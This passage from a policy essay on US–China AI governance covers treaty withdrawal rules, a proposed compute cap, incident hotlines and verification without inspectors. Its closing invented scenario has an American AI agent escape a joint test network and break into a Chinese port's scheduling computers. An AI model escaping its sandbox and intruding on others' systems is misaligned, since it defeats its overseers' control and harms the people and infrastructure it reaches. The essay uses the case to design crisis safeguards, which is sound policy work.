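Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give 12 months' notice (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting the rules for a UN commission, proposed that countries could leave treaties on technical cooperation but not disarmament treaties. On that view, a country could leave a joint testing treaty but not a ban on dangerous training. Other drafters disagreed with his lists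 and settled for the Convention's vaguer wording.

The Convention also has a rule on fundamental change of circumstances. A country can use it to leave only if all of these are true:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms what they still have to do.

International law lets a state leave a treaty if circumstances change fundamentally, but courts read this rule narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to escape a treaty about dams on the Danube. A leap in AI capability would be an especially weak excuse, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would expect one. Negotiators would be safer naming such events in the treaty and specifying what members may do about them.

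None of these rules clearly protects the US–China incident channel, which rests on public statements, not on a published treaty.

### Finke's four months

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties for guidance on how such a cap should end. Some had expiry dates, but none stated criteria for deciding that the whole treaty had achieved its purpose.

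Most of these treaties probably didn't need such criteria. Countries that ban biological weapons don't expect to want them back, but members of an AI cap would be giving up benefits they do want, so they would ask how it ends before they joined. Finke proposes a five-year cap, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the cap by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

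Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building, the members would want to be free of the cap before the data centre was ready. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

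The longest safe notice is the building time minus the time before members discover the project. The table tests Finke's figure with invented delays and building times.

| Case | Months to build | Months before discovery | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest construction so far, discovered at once | 4 | 0 | 4 months |
| The same, discovered late | 4 | 1 | 3 months |
| Planned gigawatt site | 12 | 3 | 9 months |
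| Much faster construction | 2 | 1 | 1 month |
| Better training methods on existing chips | 0 | – | None |

Four months is therefore too long if members discover a fast project late. The outsider would still have to train its model after finishing the building, which might give members extra time. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster.

A sudden capability jump is harder to handle. If an outsider learns to train a much better model on chips it already has, even a week's notice before withdrawing may be too long. But allowing instant withdrawal would also let a member that had made the breakthrough itself leave and race ahead. An emergency meeting within days, with the power to raise the cap for everyone, would be a better answer, though it would fail if the members couldn't agree.

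A short notice period also gives a country less time to change its mind about leaving, as the United States did during the year's notice it gave the WHO in 2020. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### Habits, contacts and automatic data

The regular contact that Kelly and colleagues recommend helps with false alarms, because staff learn what an ordinary delay or a badly worded message looks like. Chatham House also suggests practising with invented scenarios. Washington and Beijing could exchange a test message every day and rehearse their response to an accident every three months. Both take staff time, and rehearsals show each government's rival how it would react. Neither helps if leaders order their staff not to answer, as Beijing did after the balloon shootdown.

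Fixed technical contacts are most useful in an accident. During the WannaCry attack, experts could work together outside normal diplomacy. Chatham House suggests that allied AI institutes form rapid-response teams for AI crises. Each contact needs a deputy in case of illness or reorganisation. After a spy scandal, though, security agencies may forbid contact by the people who know their foreign counterparts best.

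Automatic data sharing can continue while governments are distracted, because it keeps running unless someone decides to stop it. The global network that detects nuclear tests automatically sends readings from its stations to Vienna. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian weapons test site, several Russian stations stopped sending data. An automatic system can therefore fail when its data matter most, though the missing data also serve as a warning. Because governments can't review each item before it is sent, they would probably agree to share only harmless data, such as scores on public tests.

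A second host country helps an arrangement keep running if a pandemic, sanctions or a war closes the site in the first. The World Weather Watch, set up in 1963, had its main centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, so no one government could shut all of them. Countries that run joint AI tests could keep copies of the tasks and results in both Singapore and Switzerland. Two secure sites cost more than one and give spies another target. They also offer little protection if the same great power puts pressure on both hosts.

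### A line built for the worst day

Ordinary networks may fail in a war or a large cyberattack. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, is a design for a hotline that would keep working. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes its three parts:

- The Puck is a simple device on which a leader writes a text message.
- The Broker chooses a route for the message.
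- ROCCS is a permanently active mesh network, in which many relay points pass messages on over several frequencies. If some fail, others can carry the message.

Messages sent over CATALINK should arrive within minutes. Its code is short and public, and each government would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts, so Beijing wouldn't have to rely on American hardware. Most existing hotlines connect only two countries, but CATALINK could connect every nuclear-armed state, which would help if a crisis involved three or four of them.

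The Nautilus Institute's early description of CATALINK, *Last Chance* (2020), presents the system as an addition to existing hotlines. The institute says the Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027, but in February 2026 it still called the system a blueprint. CATALINK would need most nuclear-armed states to take part, and none of them would have to answer a message.

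A similar line could be useful in AI accidents. A short text can give the network addresses of a runaway agent and say when its developer will shut it down. Simple code also leaves fewer flaws for an agent to exploit. The full logs would need another channel.

### Prepared texts and small steps

Officials in an emergency have little time to negotiate, so Chatham House wants them to have draft agreements ready. In 2016, for example, countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down a group of climate-warming gases. A full draft had existed for years before they had the political will to adopt it. An AI draft would settle the main duties and how to enforce them, but leave room to adapt the text to the industry and countries affected.

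Some international bodies could act without a new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's technology office write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders. Governments could also agree on "red lines" that trigger these procedures. These would be clearer if they named a specific event, such as an AI agent entering a foreign power company's control system, because governments would argue over what counts as "a serious AI incident".

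Prepared texts work best when an accident frightens governments that broadly agree on what happened. They are less useful when governments disagree about who should give up what, because governments can settle that in a draft only if they compromise before the crisis. The texts also become outdated as AI models change.

A large agreement may be easier to reach in stages. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a council led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building.

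Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for this, and they propose building up to it gradually. For example, the United States and China might begin with reports on minor incidents, then compare testing methods, then count chips, and discuss limits last. This follows Jervis's advice to split one large deal into many small ones.

Each step should also have its own written agreement, so that a dispute over one doesn't end the others. When Russia suspended New START, it could still promise to give notice of missile launches because a separate agreement covered those notices. But working in steps is slow, and someone may develop a dangerous model while the governments are still exchanging reports about minor accidents. A government may also be satisfied with the early steps and refuse the rest.

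### When inspectors have to leave

A host government can expel inspectors within a day, so an agreement that relies on them needs other ways to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys these. The table applies that paper, and the work of Scher and colleagues, to a case where the host expels inspectors.

| Method | Would it work without inspectors? | Main weakness |
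|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | No | The last count soon becomes outdated |
| Cameras in data centres | Only while the host leaves them connected | The host can switch them off |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The limits might stay, but nobody could check | The host could add faster links |
| Chips that report their location | Yes, if they stay online | Someone could steal a chip's secret key and fake its reports |
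| Secure processors that restrict what chips do | Largely, if tamper-proof | Developers still have to build and install them |
| Satellites, power use and chip sales | Yes | They reveal little about what a chip is computing |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | They take great risks, and may not exist |

Location reports rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so timing replies to several servers can show roughly which region it is in.

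In 2024, most of the technical verification methods were years from ready. If inspectors had to leave now, governments would depend mainly on satellites, spies and chip sales records. These could reveal a large new data centre but probably not a forbidden training run inside an old one. An agreement should therefore specify what happens if inspectors are expelled, such as an automatic meeting or a temporary ban on chip deliveries.

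### A blockade during a joint test

This invented scenario is only meant to illustrate how the features might work together. A few years from now, American and Chinese engineers are in Singapore, running the same cyber tests on their own countries' models and comparing the scores. China then begins a naval blockade of Taiwan. That night, an American AI agent escapes the test network and breaks into the computers that schedule ships at Xiamen, a Chinese port facing Taiwan.

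| Day | Without the design features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington cancels all AI contacts with China in protest. The engineers go home without shutting down the test properly | Washington uses the escape clause to suspend testing for 60 days. It must keep answering incident messages |
| 2 | The port stops working. Chinese investigators find an American model in its systems and suspect an attack | The port stops working, and Beijing suspects an attack. A Chinese engineer asks a known American contact about it |
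| 3 | American staff find the agent, but lawyers tell them not to write to Beijing | The Americans use a prepared form to send the agent's addresses and a shutdown time |
| 4 | China attacks an American port's computers in return | Chinese staff watch the agent stop on time and check its logs, which the test had automatically copied to Switzerland |
| 60 | There are no talks, and nobody has a date for any | The suspension ends. Washington returns and pays for the next test, or asks for one extension |

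An escape clause makes the largest difference on the first day of a crisis, because it lets Washington punish Beijing without closing the channel the two countries use to communicate about incidents. American and Chinese engineers then need to know each other well enough to use that channel. Keeping a copy of the incident logs in Switzerland helps because Chinese officials would have little reason to trust logs that came only from the Americans.

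Some Chinese officials would still suspect that Washington had planned the break-in and then staged a helpful shutdown. If the port's failure had sunk a ship, China's leaders might retaliate whatever the logs showed. None of the features would end the blockade either.

If American and Chinese warships began firing at each other on day 10, the arrangement would probably fail even with all these features. Security agencies would forbid the engineers to talk, someone would cut the data feed, and no realistic penalty would bring Washington back after 60 days. A simple text line between the leaders might survive, because each would still need a way to say that an attack on the other's networks was an accident.
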